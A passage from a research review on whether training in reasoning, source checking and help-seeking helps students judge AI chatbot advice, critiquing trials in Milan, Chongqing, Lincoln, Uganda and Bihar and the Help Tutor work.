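However, trained students saw the line "Remember the skills you learned during the game" just before the case. The trial therefore shows that students with a chatbot will use a skill they learned minutes earlier if someone reminds them to. It had no delayed test, so it does not show whether they would use the skill at home a month later, without a reminder.

GPT-5 also scored students' writing on the same features that the game had taught. Its rubric gives a middling mark for falsifiability to a sentence such as "This works best for alumni in corporate settings", which a student can learn to add without thinking harder about the plan. Asirvatham and colleagues acknowledge that the scores cover only what students wrote, not how they reasoned.

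The effects look smaller in scale points than in standard deviations. Based on the reported coefficients and overall average, training without ChatGPT raised the falsifiability score from roughly 1.4 to 2.3 out of 5 and the mechanisms score from about 3.0 to 3.3. The rubric's example of a 2 for falsifiability is "Results may vary." After a few minutes of training, students were on average still far from testing a plan thoroughly.

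### Why the raters did not reward it

After adjustment for differences between the groups, ChatGPT raised the raters' score by 0.86 points from a baseline of 2.09, which is the regression constant, not the control group's average. The unadjusted averages were 2.24 for students with neither treatment, 2.14 with training only, 3.07 with ChatGPT only and 3.04 with both.

The rubric explains much of this. Raters gave high marks for awareness to answers that combined several channels, such as alumni newsletters and reunion events, with specific campaigns. For usage, they looked for easier buying, discounts and reasons to come back. Neither scale gave marks for explaining why a campaign would work or whom it would not reach. In an answer of about 180 words, a trained student who wrote a sentence about a plan's limits had less room for another channel or discount.

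Asirvatham and colleagues compared answers that were similar in other respects. Scores were 0.11 to 0.16 lower for each extra point on falsifiability, 0.17 to 0.24 lower for each extra point on mechanisms, and about 0.1 higher for each additional idea. Answers whose ideas were one standard deviation further from those of other students scored about 0.3 points lower. These are correlations, and some of the unusual ideas may have been worse, so the results don't prove that raters marked ideas down for being unusual.

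Asirvatham and colleagues conclude that the training worked but the marking did not reward it. They argue that schools that want diverse ideas have to reward them. In the university's own report, *Better evaluations with ChatGPT. Critical thinking broadens ideas*, Renda makes the same point about companies that hire and promote people by fixed criteria. This is plausible, but nobody tested whether the more unusual recommendations would have sold more merchandise. The trial's registration, Asirvatham's *Causal Reasoning and AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2025), also lists ratings of novelty, feasibility and quality that could have helped to settle this, but the paper does not report them.

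The researchers also compared the answers with recommendations from a marketing professor, the shop's manager and an experienced alumnus. ChatGPT brought students' answers closer to all three, but training did not. This comparison doesn't show whether the raters judged too narrowly, because it also favours conventional recommendations.

Training may have lowered the score a little. After adjustment, training alone lowered it by 0.11 points, which Asirvatham and colleagues mark as significant at the 1% level. Without adjustment, the fall was 0.10 points and not significant. A tenth of a point on a five-point scale matters little in practice. Still, Asirvatham and colleagues state in the abstract of their Centre for Economic Policy Research version that neither treatment harms any outcome, and "no clear harm" would be more accurate.

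### What the Milan trial cannot show about wrong answers

Asirvatham and colleagues planted no errors in ChatGPT's advice and did not record which suggestions students accepted or rejected. The case also had no single right answer. The trial therefore did not measure over-reliance, under-reliance or discrimination. Students who have learned to ask why a plan should work may also be better at finding flaws in a chatbot's plan, but that needs a separate test.

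The task also gave students little chance to benefit from catching mistakes. Language models answer marketing questions well, and first-year students know much less about the subject, so following ChatGPT was usually a good decision. On a task where the chatbot was often wrong, the same training might have raised the score.

The results offer some evidence that the training did not make students suspicious of AI. Among students with ChatGPT access, 92% of the trained and 88% of the untrained reported complying, and the two groups' scores were almost the same. If the game had put students off ChatGPT, the trained group should have lost part of the large gain from having access. The Bocconi game gave students no reason to distrust ChatGPT, unlike the Estonian text, which had warned students about its mistakes.

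A survey question came closer to measuring students' tendency to accept AI suggestions. Before and after the case, students rated the statement "If AI suggests a solution, I tend to accept it automatically" from 1 to 7. The average beforehand was 3.6, but the paper gives no results from the second survey, although the registration lists automation bias (accepting a machine's output without checking it) among the outcomes. Self-ratings did not predict what the French students did with a chatbot, so even a clear change in the ratings would have been weak evidence of a change in behavior.

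OpenAI's announcement of the results, *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026), goes further than the paper in stating that "students weren't simply handing over their assignments to ChatGPT", because they had to choose what to ask, evaluate the responses and decide what to submit. Students could do all this, but the researchers did not measure how many did. According to the paper, the study's design does not trace the students' thinking and cannot show whether they learned anything from ChatGPT or only obtained better text.

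### Thirteen classes and OpenAI's part in the study

The researchers assigned whole classes, and there were only 13, three or four to a group. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2022) gives a formula for how much precision a trial loses this way, 1 + (M − 1)ρ, where M is the number of students in a class and ρ is the correlation between classmates' answers. With 81 students in a class and a correlation of only 0.05, the result is 5, so the 1,053 students would provide about as much information as 211 unrelated ones.

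Asirvatham and colleagues adjusted for similarities between students, but they divided the 13 classes into 50 smaller clusters by native language and type of high school. Their calculation therefore treats two classmates as unrelated if only one went to a science high school, even though they sat in the same room and had the same treatment. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) explain in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* that clustering matters when treatment is assigned by group, as it was here by class. Counting 50 clusters instead of 13 probably makes the p-values too small.

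The largest effects would probably hold up in a stricter analysis, because ChatGPT's effect on the score and the training's effect on falsifiability are each more than ten times their reported standard errors. The interactions are less certain. For falsifiability, the interaction is only about twice its reported standard error, so the finding that ChatGPT strengthens the training's effect could easily disappear. The registration's estimate that the trial could detect small effects was calculated as if the researchers had assigned 800 students individually.

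The researchers could check the results without assuming anything about how similar classmates are, by recalculating the effects under every possible assignment of classes and seeing how often chance alone gives a difference as large as the real one. Their rules allowed 34,560 ways to assign the 13 classes (24 for each of two programmes with four classes, and 60 for the third, which had five). The paper does not report such a test.

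OpenAI makes the product that the trial tested, and four of the 12 authors worked for the company, three as employees and one as a paid contractor. OpenAI models also rated the reasoning, identified the ideas and measured the distances between them, although an Anthropic model helped settle doubtful matches between ideas. OpenAI's involvement is least likely to have affected the raters' score, because people marked the answers without knowing who had used ChatGPT. It is more likely to have affected the rise in coherent logic with ChatGPT, because GPT-5 may rate text more highly when another OpenAI model helped to write it. That bias cannot explain the gains from training without ChatGPT. The researchers registered the trial and its main outcomes on 28 October 2025, the day before it began.

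### A five-step procedure for vocational students

The trial in Chongqing did plant flaws in the AI's advice. Its entry in a public trial registry, *Learning to evaluate generative AI advice*, describes 480 second-year students at three vocational colleges. The lead researcher, Senhao Xiong, is at Khon Kaen University in Thailand. Six teachers each taught four classes of 20, which a computer assigned to four different groups: AI and training, AI only, training only, or neither.

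A good teacher therefore benefits all four groups equally. But a teacher who has just taught the procedure to one class may unintentionally use it with another. Still, having 24 small classes makes the trial more informative than its number of students suggests. With the same correlation of 0.05 between classmates, the 120 students in each Chongqing group provide about as much information as 62 unrelated students, while the 249 students in Bocconi's control group provide about as much as 49.

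All the classes followed the same career-planning course, with four weekly sessions of 45 minutes in March and April 2026. The AI groups used a Qwen model, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, with web search switched off. The trained groups learned a procedure called TRACE, which has five steps:

1. Target the decision.
2. Review evidence and uncertainty.
3. Assess alternatives and consequences.
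4. Clarify criteria and trade-offs.
5. Execute, evaluate and update.

For example, a student might have to choose between a factory job and another year of study. The student first writes down the exact choice and its limits, such as a June deadline and no money for fees. The second step is to separate what they know about each option from what they are guessing, and the third is to work out where each could lead. The student then decides whether a steady income matters more than better prospects later. The last step is to choose, and to name the news that would change the decision, such as a scholarship offer.

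None of these steps is specific to AI, so TRACE resembles the Bocconi game more than the French workshop. It differs from the game in how the support ended. Students began with full prompts for every step, which shrank over the course to guided, reduced and minimal versions and finally to a single cue. If the prompts had stayed, as the requirement to give reasons did for Tao's students, the TRACE students could have followed them without learning the procedure.

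Students took Xiong's first main test five days after an assessment in which they still had their support. They worked through a new scenario without TRACE or AI, and markers scored six aspects of the decision out of four points each, for a maximum of 24. These aspects closely follow the five steps, so trained students had practised what the markers were looking for, much as the Bocconi students had.

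Other trials show why it matters to test students after taking the AI away. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports a series of experiments with 1,222 people in which AI help improved people's results while they had it. After about ten minutes of help, people who lost the AI did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. By contrast, *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found that undergraduates who studied a new topic with AI did better on unaided tests immediately and, by a smaller margin, a week later. The gains lasted for students who used the AI as a tutor and faded for those who had it write for them. Neither study included training in reasoning. The four groups in Chongqing could show whether such training protects students from the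 losses that Liu and colleagues found.

### Ten pieces of advice, some of them flawed

The second main test measured appropriate reliance directly. After the TRACE prompts had ended, every student judged the same ten pieces of AI advice, which were of five kinds. The invented examples below are for a student who has to live at home to care for a parent and prefers steady pay to high pay.

| Kind of advice | Example | Sound response |
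|---|---|---|
| Correct | Apply to a local firm that pays a fixed salary | Accept it |
| Factual error | Pay for a certificate because local firms require it, when they do not | Reject the claim |
| Omitted constraint | Take a job in Shanghai | Reject it, because the student has to live at home |
| Value mismatch | Sell cars locally on commission, because the best sellers earn most | Reject it, because the pay is unsteady |
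| Insufficient information | Choose one of two local firms, without knowing either's working hours | Find out the hours first |

Only the second kind resembles a wrong solution to a maths puzzle. Advice that omits a constraint or does not fit the student's values can be true and still be bad, as when an AI comment is sensible in general but does not suit a particular essay. The last kind requires students to withhold judgement, which they cannot do on a test that only lets them accept or reject.

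A student earned credit for an item only with a suitable action, a final judgement that fitted the case, and an adequate explanation. A student who rejected bad advice for a bad reason, as some of Tao's students did with the invented theory, therefore got no credit. Neither did a student who made the right decision but explained it poorly, so part of any advantage for the trained group could come from practice at writing explanations.

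A single total score can also hide indiscriminate distrust. The registry entry does not give the number of items of each kind, but if there were two of each, eight of the ten pieces of advice would be flawed or incomplete, and a student who distrusted everything would be right to doubt most of them. Students also have to explain the flaw, which limits this advantage, but a fair assessment still requires separate results for the correct advice, to show whether trained students rejected it more often.

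The trial collected data that could answer this. Students gave their own judgement before seeing the advice and could then revise it, and Xiong recorded how often they corrected a wrong judgement and how often they abandoned a right one. If training helps students tell good advice from bad, trained students should abandon fewer right judgements without correcting fewer wrong ones, but if it only makes them warier, they should do both less often.

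The main comparison is between the two groups that had AI during the course. About 220 students from the other two groups also took the test, which would allow Xiong to check whether training in reasoning helps students judge AI advice even if the course gave them no AI to practise with.

### Late registration and missing students

Xiong registered the trial on 30 August 2026, almost four months after collecting the last data, and acknowledges in the entry that the registration was retrospective. According to the entry, an internal plan named the two main outcomes, and the team fixed the answer key on 11 February, before recruiting students. Outsiders cannot confirm this because neither the plan nor the data are public. The entry also lists 11 further outcomes, which leaves plenty of room to emphasise whichever turned out best. Xiong enrolled every eligible class without first calculating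 how many the trial needed, so a finding of no difference could simply mean that the trial was too small.

Students also dropped out unevenly. In the group with both AI and training, 114 of 120 students took the ten-item test, compared with 103 of 120 in the group with AI only. If both groups averaged five out of ten among the students who took it, including the missing students could put either group ahead by almost one item. That extreme case assumes that every missing student in one group would have scored ten and every missing student in the other zero. The real distortion is probably much smaller, but a reported advantage of half an item would need careful checking. Fewer students took the delayed test without support, 419 of the original 480.

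The registry entry gives no scores for any group, and no paper on the trial had appeared by early December 2026.

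## Teaching students to check sources and claims: trials in the United States, Uganda and India

The trials in Milan and Chongqing have not yet shown whether training in reasoning helps students catch an AI's mistakes. A larger body of research, much of it older than ChatGPT, tests whether schools can teach students to judge websites, news stories and health claims. Some trials in this research had more than 10,000 students, and a few retested them months later, which researchers have rarely done in trials with chatbots. It is less certain that these skills carry over to judging AI output.

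### How fact-checkers read a website

Lateral reading, the practice of leaving a page to see what others say about it, comes from a study of experts. Wineburg and McGrew (2017), in *Lateral Reading*, asked 10 professional fact-checkers, 10 historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates to judge unfamiliar websites, and recorded their screens. Breakstone, Smith and colleagues (2021) report in *Lateral reading* that the historians and students tended to read vertically, from top to bottom. They examined the web address, considered the prose and clicked on the site's own links, but rarely left the site. The fact-checkers left almost at once to search for the organisation behind it, and reached more accurate judgements in less time.

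The website of the International Life Sciences Institute shows how this works. It has a dot-org address, and the institute describes itself as a nonprofit providing science that improves health. A lateral reader would take these steps:

1. Put off reading the page closely. The address proves little, because anyone who pays a fee can register a dot-org site.
2. Open a new tab and search for the institute's name.
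3. Look down the list of results before clicking, and choose one from a publisher with a known reputation.
4. Read just enough to learn who is behind the site. Andrews (2022), in *It doesn’t take long to learn how to spot misinformation online*, reports that giant food corporations back the institute and that it has long been a platform for fighting regulation. Education Week (2023) adds that the confectionery company Mars cut ties with it to avoid "advocacy-led studies" and that Coca-Cola left in 2021.
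5. Go back to the page knowing this, or find a better source.

The institute's claims about sugar could still be true. Lateral reading takes a minute or two and gives the student a reason to look for evidence from someone with less at stake. A student who reads vertically could spend an hour on the institute's site without learning who funds it, since the institute has no reason to advertise that.

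Fact-checkers also know which publishers to trust and how search engines rank their results, so the 2017 study could not show that their habit of leaving the page made them accurate. It also could not show that teenagers would learn the habit in a few lessons.

### Six lessons in Lincoln, Nebraska

Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues tested this with 499 high-school students in Lincoln, Nebraska (*Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, 2022). In spring 2019, 271 students had six 50-minute lessons as part of their compulsory government course, and 228 had the usual course. The lessons came from Civic Online Reasoning, a free curriculum that the Stanford History Education Group developed with support from Google.org, Google's charitable arm. The students' regular teachers taught the lessons after some training.

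In the third lesson, the teacher first shows the class how not to judge a website, using the Against Malaria Foundation's site as an example. Its dot-com address, plain design and red donation tabs might make a student wary. Groups of students then search for the foundation and learn that GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, considers it highly cost-effective. The class next looks at a tweet from Joseph Mercola, who describes himself as a physician and had over 280,000 followers. A search shows that Mercola sells supplements and that the US Food and Drug Administration had warned Mercola's company three times about illegal claims for its products.

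The two examples teach students not to judge a source by whether it looks doubtful or respectable. A student who learned only to be suspicious would wrongly distrust the malaria charity. The end-of-semester test included fewer trustworthy sources.

| Task in the final test | Is distrust the right response? |
|---|---|
| Explain the problem with an article on millennials' spending "presented by the Bank of America" | Yes |
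| Judge an unknown user's photo said to show Fukushima's effects on flowers | Yes |
| Judge a climate website sponsored by fossil fuel companies | Yes |
| Compare a Department of Labor chart with an infographic that names no source | Only for the infographic |
| Compare a well-sourced Wikipedia entry on gun control with a gun-lobby text on a university webpage | Only for the webpage |
| Judge unattributed information from an unknown user | Yes |

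Students who distrusted everything would have leaned toward the right answer on four of the six tasks. Full credit also required sound reasons, so suspicion alone would not have earned them a high score. But the scores reflect both the ability to find out who is behind a source and a greater readiness to doubt, and there is no way to tell from them how much each contributed.

Students clearly improved but were still far from expert. In *A 'Good News' Story*, Sawchuk (2020) reports on an early version of the study, with about 460 students. Those who had the lessons gained about 2.5 points on a 14-point scale, and the others gained just over half a point, a difference of about two points, or a seventh of the scale. In the published version, scores rose by 71% with the lessons and 25% without, according to Edutopia's *What Fact-Checkers Know About Media Literacy—and Students Should, Too* (2022).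 Some accounts describe this as doubling or nearly doubling, which is generous, and the percentages look large partly because students started with such low scores. Andrews reports that even after the lessons, students earned only half the available points.

Accounts also differ on whether the researchers matched the groups or assigned them at random. Wineburg and colleagues describe a "matched/control design" in a summary of their 2021 preprint, while the curriculum website's summary of *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* refers to a "cluster-randomized" analysis. Both fit Sawchuk's description, in which the researchers compared the district's six high schools in demographically similar pairs and randomly assigned half of the schools to use the lessons. The study was therefore a cluster-randomised trial with matched schools.

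With only six schools in the trial, the ones that used the lessons would do better in all three pairs one time in eight by chance, even if the lessons had no effect. Random assignment makes the trial stronger, but an unusually good teacher or keen school could account for part of the gain. The researchers also wrote both the curriculum and the test. Sawchuk mentions preliminary evidence that Black students and students who did not speak English at home improved less than their classmates.

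In an earlier pilot, six teachers in a West Coast district taught a first draft of the lessons to 441 students. The students' scores rose significantly, but there was no comparison group. Based on the students' answers and discussions with teachers, Wineburg and colleagues decided to teach fewer strategies more thoroughly and give more of the time to lateral reading.

### College students who left the page and still got it wrong

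*Improving college students’ fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction* (Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial in which it is harder to mistake students’ suspicion for good judgement. It compared 136 first-year students at an American university who were taught lateral reading with 94 students who took the same civics course without the lessons. Four instructors each taught both kinds of class, so differences between instructors should matter less than they could in the Lincoln trial. The trained classes spent six sessions learning and practising the method, and received three homework assignments.

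Before and after the lessons, students rated how much they trusted four pieces of online content and explained why. Some of the content was accurate but did not look it, such as a photograph of beetles attached to the roof of a dog's mouth and a news story about a school district that had armed its students with rocks. Other content was false, such as a clinic's page on treating cancer with baking soda. Students got the top score of 4 only if they had searched beyond the page and reached the right level of trust.

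| Problem type, after the lessons | Top score, trained students | Top score, other students |
|---|---|---|
| Fake news | 43.7% | 1.1% |
| Photograph | 28.7% | 1.1% |
| Science or medical claim | 24.3% | 0.0% |
| Evidence from an interested party | 14.2% | 1.2% |

A student who correctly guessed that baking soda does not cure cancer, but did not look it up, scored only 1, so the figures for the untrained students do not mean that 99% of them were wrong. The gap in the table therefore mostly shows that trained students had started searching, and is weaker evidence of how much more accurate their judgements were. Brodsky and colleagues do not report the separate results for true and false content needed to calculate d′, the measure of discrimination.

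Trained students reached the top score on about one problem in four, and 39% never reached it. Students who reached it at least once had attempted more of the homework (2.2 assignments on average, against 1.8), although diligent students may simply do better at both. They had started with no better general knowledge of how the media work than the others. Before the lessons, the whole sample answered 74% of the media questions correctly, but only 7% of students checked and correctly judged even one problem. Knowing that media messages can be biased did little to make students check a particular one, much as the French students' questionnaire answers about AI did not predict what they did with a chatbot.

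Breakstone and colleagues found a similar gap between searching and judging correctly among 87 students on an online nutrition course. The students completed four one-hour modules of videos, exercises and screen recordings of an expert at work. Their average test score rose from 3.95 to 7.08 out of 13. There was no comparison group, but the two sections of the course took the two versions of the test in opposite orders, and both improved.

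In one task, students judged whether a website that contradicts the scientific consensus on climate change was a trustworthy source on global warming. Before the modules, 3 of the 87 students left the site to check it, and afterwards 67 did. But only 36 of those 67 correctly questioned its credibility. The other 31 either decided that the site was credible or rejected it for an irrelevant reason.

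Students practiced only on nutrition topics, but the lessons carried over to tests on social and political topics. Bad habits also became rarer. For example, the number of students who thought a dot-org address made a site trustworthy fell from 23 to 7. However, the instructions told students that they could open a new tab and search if that would help, a reminder they would not get at home.

Other programmes have taught lateral reading in more classrooms. *Civic Online Reasoning Across the Curriculum* (McGrew and Breakstone, 2022) reports that 574 students improved after lessons built into subjects such as biology and geography. *Instruction Increases Canadian Students' Preference for and Use of Lateral Reading Strategies* (Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues) is a study of a curriculum called CTRL-F with 2,278 middle and high-school students, though only 316 of them were in classes that had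 a comparison class with the same teacher.

Researchers have also begun to study what teachers and students talk about in these lessons. *Discussing Credibility and Corroboration* (2026), in the American Educational Research Journal, examines how students reason aloud about sources and claims while learning lateral reading. *Conversations After Lateral Reading* analyses whole-class discussions in six high-school social studies classes to see whether they focused on the example at hand or on skills students could use again. A class might discuss only whether the malaria charity is a good one, when discussing how they found out would help them more with the next website. The paper's subtitle, "Supporting Teachers to Focus on Process, Not Content", emphasises the reusable skills.

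### How large the effects are and how long they last

*Judging a text by its author* (Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner, 2025) combined 64 controlled studies of teaching people to judge sources, with 17,120 participants in total. The average effect was 0.42 standard deviations. Fourteen of the studies tested lateral reading, which had the largest average effect of the four approaches compared, at 0.55 standard deviations. Results varied so much that another study of lateral reading could plausibly find anything from a small negative effect to a very large positive one.

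The effect also depends on what researchers measure. Across all four approaches, training improved students' search behaviour by 0.51 standard deviations but their judgements of credibility by only 0.29. The nutrition course showed the same pattern on a smaller scale. Schools that want students to get better at telling good sources from bad should expect an improvement closer to 0.29.

Even that may be optimistic. About half the results Fendt and colleagues collected were statistically significant, but one of their analyses estimates that only 16% would be if every result had been published (with a range of 6 to 32%). A gap that wide usually means that studies which found no effect were less likely to be published. Fendt and colleagues nevertheless consider publication bias unlikely, and two standard checks found no sign of it. Correcting for the tendency of small studies to report larger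 effects lowered the overall average only slightly, to 0.36.

Few trials of lateral reading show whether the habit lasts. Brodsky and colleagues called this an open question after their college trial. *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions*, a large recent experiment, retested 2,666 adults in Germany after two weeks. Some had learned to check news outlets by lateral reading, and others to check specific claims by searching online. Both groups became slightly better at telling trustworthy from untrustworthy information, though not every gain was statistically significant. After two weeks, the control group had also improved, and the differences between the groups were no longer distinguishable from zero.

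On average in the German results, lateral reading lowered trust in untrustworthy sources, and searching for claims raised trust in trustworthy ones. Neither intervention backfired. These shifts were small, but they look like improved judgement, because a lesson that only made people more suspicious would have lowered trust in both kinds of source.

### Health claims in East African schools

The Informed Health Choices project teaches children to judge claims about medical treatments, and its first large trial is among the strongest evidence that schools can teach this kind of critical thinking. In *Effects of the Informed Health Choices primary school intervention*, Nsangi and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 120 primary schools in central Uganda to use the project's materials or teach as usual. Children in the schools using the materials had nine 80-minute lessons in one term, 12 hours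 in total, with a textbook in the form of a comic. More than 10,000 children from both groups, mostly aged 10 to 12, took the test at the end.

The lessons covered 12 concepts. A neighbour might claim that a herbal paste heals burns because it healed her own. A child who has learned the concepts would ask whether the burn might have healed anyway, and whether anyone had compared people who used the paste with similar people who did not. Other concepts are that a treatment isn't good simply because it is old or new, and that a person selling a treatment may have a reason to exaggerate.

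The test had 24 multiple-choice questions, two for each concept. Children who were taught the concepts averaged 62%, compared with 43% in the other schools, a difference of more than one standard deviation. Passing required at least 13 correct answers, and 69% of the taught children passed, compared with 27% of the others. With 60 schools in each group, good teachers or keen schools are much less likely to explain the difference than in Lincoln.

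The advantage lasted for at least a year. In a follow-up, Nsangi and colleagues (2020) found that the taught children averaged 69% and the others 53%, and that 80% of the taught children passed, compared with 52% of the others. Both groups had improved since the first test, but the comparison group had improved more, so the gap was narrower, though still large. About a third of the original children did not take the second test, with similar proportions missing from each group. If weaker students were more likely to miss it, that would help to explain why both averages rose.

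Researchers then adapted the material for secondary schools in Kenya, Rwanda and Uganda. Chesire and colleagues (2023) pooled the three randomised trials, which covered 244 schools and 11,344 students. The pass rate on the test was about 33 percentage points higher among students who had the ten lessons than in the comparison schools. Results that hold up in three countries are rare in this field.

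The questions in the project's tests closely follow the lessons, so the results show that children can apply a concept when prompted, but not how often they think of it in everyday life, such as when a relative recommends a remedy. Most of the 12 concepts are reasons to doubt a claim, and the results do not include separate rates for accepting sound claims and rejecting unsound ones. They therefore cannot rule out that some taught children became too doubtful of treatments that work.

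### Four sessions in Bihar

In the Indian state of Bihar, Amar, Badrinathan, Chauchard and Sichart (2025) tested a course that covered true claims as well as false ones. *Countering Misinformation Early* reports their field experiment with about 13,500 students in 583 villages, run with a state government agency. In four classroom sessions over about four months, students learned how to check information, why people fall for rumours, and which common health beliefs are false. The comparison group took English lessons instead, so that both groups got similar attention.

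Trained students were significantly better at telling true information from false. They also relied more on science in their health decisions and less on unreliable news sources. These effects persisted when Amar and colleagues surveyed the students again four months after the course. By then, the students were also better at judging political stories, although the course had been about health. Their parents had become better at telling true from false too, which suggests that the students discussed the lessons at home.

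Testing whether students can tell true from false comes closer to measuring discrimination than the Ugandan pass rate does. The transfer to politics also matters because political beliefs are usually harder to change than beliefs about remedies. An earlier experiment in Bihar suggests that the length of the course matters. Badrinathan (2021) gave adults one hour of media literacy training at home before the 2019 general election, and on average it did not make them significantly better at identifying false stories. The two experiments also differ in other ways, including the age of the participants and the stories they judged, so they do not show how many hours a course needs.

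### Using these skills on a chatbot's answers

Fact-checkers ask three questions about an unfamiliar source: who is behind the information, what the evidence is, and what other sources say. The first question is the most useful in lateral reading, but it hardly helps with a chatbot, because the same company is behind the right answers and the wrong ones. Learning that OpenAI makes ChatGPT might make a student trust it more or less in general, but it can't help them tell which answers are right.

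Lateral reading also begins when a reader lands on an unfamiliar site, but a chatbot that a student uses every day feels familiar, and its answers all have the same layout and tone and appear under the same name. Students would need some other signal to start checking, and such a signal seldom arose for learners in the statistics course with planted errors.

Wineburg and Ziv (2024), in *What Makes Students (and the Rest of Us) Fall for AI Misinformation?*, argue that students cannot count on a false answer sounding wrong, because they do not know much yet. One of them asked a chatbot about the Battle of Lexington, which began the American Revolution. The chatbot answered that an unknown British soldier had started the fighting and that two or three British soldiers had died. Neither claim would strike a student as odd, but nobody knows who fired first, and no British soldier was killed.

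Their remedy is to search the wider web, starting with Wikipedia, whose articles have to cite sources that readers can look up. The Lexington answer has no source to check, so the student checks a claim instead, picking a specific detail, such as the number of dead, and looking for it elsewhere. This is closer to the second German intervention than to the first, and the German adults who searched for claims became somewhat more trusting of good sources.

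When a chatbot names a source, the student can search for it. If the search finds no trace of the study, the chatbot may well have invented it, and the student has good reason to set the claim aside. If the source exists but is an industry group, such as the food companies' institute, lateral reading works as it would for any website. The hardest case is a real and reputable source that does not support the claim. Its reputation would reassure a lateral reader, who would find the mistake only by reading the source itself, a slow step that fact-checkers try to put off.

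The Digital Inquiry Group, formerly the Stanford History Education Group, has written a lesson called *AI Chatbot Claims* as part of a project with iCivics, an American civics education organisation. Students first learn how chatbots produce information, then use critical thinking and lateral reading to investigate claims that a chatbot has made. No trial of the lesson's effect on students appears to have been published. The Lincoln results can't show whether it works, because the students there judged websites, posts and charts that people had made. The nearest evidence comes from the small American study of a lesson on hallucinations. It had no control group, and after the lesson students took much more care on only one of two tasks.

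Wineburg and Ziv also recommend teaching students about AI's weaknesses. They cite researchers at Purdue University who showed people that AI models struggled to recognise the faces of Black and brown people. The participants understood this and became more sceptical of other AI responses, which Wineburg and Ziv count as a success. But trouble recognising faces is little evidence of whether an answer on the American Revolution is correct, so the added scepticism may be only the general suspicion that the Estonian text seems to have produced.

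Searching also has the problem the Estonian teachers' newspaper raised, that sources may agree without being independent, and a chatbot may now have written some of the pages. Students would do better to find a page whose author they can identify, and ask about it the question they could not usefully ask about the chatbot's answer.

The Ugandan lessons may suit chatbots better in one respect, because they teach children to examine the reasons given for a claim, whoever makes it. If a chatbot recommends a supplement, a student could ask whether anyone has compared people who took it with similar people who did not. The chatbot might describe a comparison that never took place, so the student would still have to look it up. The children in the first trial took their tests years before ChatGPT existed, and the project's published results concern claims made by people.

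A search also helps little with a comment on an essay or a solution to an unpublished maths puzzle. Students have to judge these directly, which usually requires some knowledge of the subject.

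## Teaching students when to ask for help: theory and the Help Tutor trials

A student who knows too little about a subject to judge an answer needs help, and students differ widely in whether and how they ask for it. Psychologists have studied this as academic help-seeking since the early 1980s. Their theory includes a stage at which the student judges the help, but most of their research is about asking for it. Carnegie Mellon University's Help Tutor, the main attempt to train help-seeking with a computer, also focuses on asking.

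### From noticing a problem to judging the help

In 1981 the American developmental psychologist Sharon Nelson-Le Gall described help-seeking as a series of stages. A student stuck on a problem about the angles of a triangle would go through them like this:

1. Notice the need for help. A student who wrongly believes that the answer is right never gets past this stage.
2. Decide to ask instead of struggling on, guessing or giving up.
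3. Choose a helper, such as a teacher, a friend or a website.
4. Ask, which means putting the difficulty into words that the helper can use.
5. Evaluate the help, and decide whether to use it, ask again or try someone else.

Nelson-Le Gall also distinguished two kinds of help-seeking. Instrumental help-seeking is asking for the hint or explanation needed to solve a problem oneself, and executive help-seeking is asking for the finished answer. A student who asks what the angles of a triangle add up to is seeking instrumental help, while one who asks for the size of the missing angle is seeking executive help. Instrumental help makes a student less dependent the next time, although psychologists had tended to treat asking for help as a sign of dependence.

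Most of the studies that Li, Che Hassan and Saharuddin review in *College Student's Academic Help-Seeking Behavior* link help-seeking to better academic results. But asking others to do the work is sometimes linked to poorer results and more anxiety. These are mostly correlations, and students who ask good questions may also work harder.

Neither kind of help-seeking guarantees that a student will judge the reply well. A student who asks a chatbot for an explanation, intending to solve the problem alone, may accept a false one, while a student who asks for the finished answer may check every line of it.

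### Why students avoid asking

Much of the research is about why students who need help don't ask for it. In a 1997 study of adolescents in maths classes, Allison Ryan and Paul Pintrich found that students who doubted their ability in maths, or their ability to get on with others, felt more threatened by asking for help, and that those who felt threatened were more likely to avoid it. The students who most need an explanation may therefore be the least willing to ask for one.

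The goals of a class also affect whether students ask for help. Asking a question is a normal part of learning when the teacher emphasises understanding, but when students are competing to look clever, asking one shows that they are behind. Stuart Karabenick found that college students who thought their class was about not looking incompetent were more inclined to avoid help. Richard Newman, who studied younger children, used the term "adaptive help-seeking" for asking a suitable person for help when it is necessary, with a question that fits the difficulty.

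In their review, Li and colleagues add that some students avoid asking because they value working independently, and that students from poorer families are more likely to expect a bad reaction from teachers. Shih (2022), in *A cross-cultural study of academic help-seeking among postgraduate-taught students*, surveyed 104 students at a Scottish university and found that confidence in their studies and with other people mattered as much for Chinese students as for British ones.

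A chatbot removes much of this social threat, since nobody else sees the question. Students tend to find asking in person more threatening than asking in other ways, according to Li and colleagues' review. If chatbots make it easier to decide to ask, more students will reach the stage of evaluating the help, and more of the difficulty will be in that stage.

### The neglected last stage

Students who accept AI feedback uncritically go wrong at the fifth stage, evaluating the help. The French students who worked on science problems with ChatGPT, for example, had all asked for help, but most took the first answer and stopped, even when it was vague. Evaluating help means judging whether it is correct and whether the student now understands. When the helper is a teacher, students can usually assume the help is correct and concentrate on whether they understand it.

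This probably explains why researchers paid the fifth stage so little attention. Pupils who never asked for help were an obvious problem, and a pupil who doubted every explanation from a maths teacher would be wrong far more often than right. Li and colleagues include evaluating the outcome in their account of the process, but they write mainly about where students look for help and why they do or don't ask.

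Students got unreliable help before chatbots existed. In one study that Li and colleagues describe, 80 students drew pictures of how they look for academic help, and 59% turned to a classmate, friend or relative. A friend's explanation of statistics can be as wrong as a chatbot's, but students usually have some idea how good their friends are at the subject, and a friend who is guessing often sounds unsure.

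### Guessing and clicking through hints

In the early 2000s Vincent Aleven, Ido Roll, Bruce McLaren and Kenneth Koedinger had unusually detailed records of how students ask for help, because a computer program, the Geometry Cognitive Tutor, logged every request. The program came from Koedinger's laboratory at Carnegie Mellon. It sets problems, marks each step immediately and gives hints on request. Early hints explain the principle that applies, and the last one, the "bottom-out hint", tells the student exactly what to enter. The program also has a glossary of theorems with examples.

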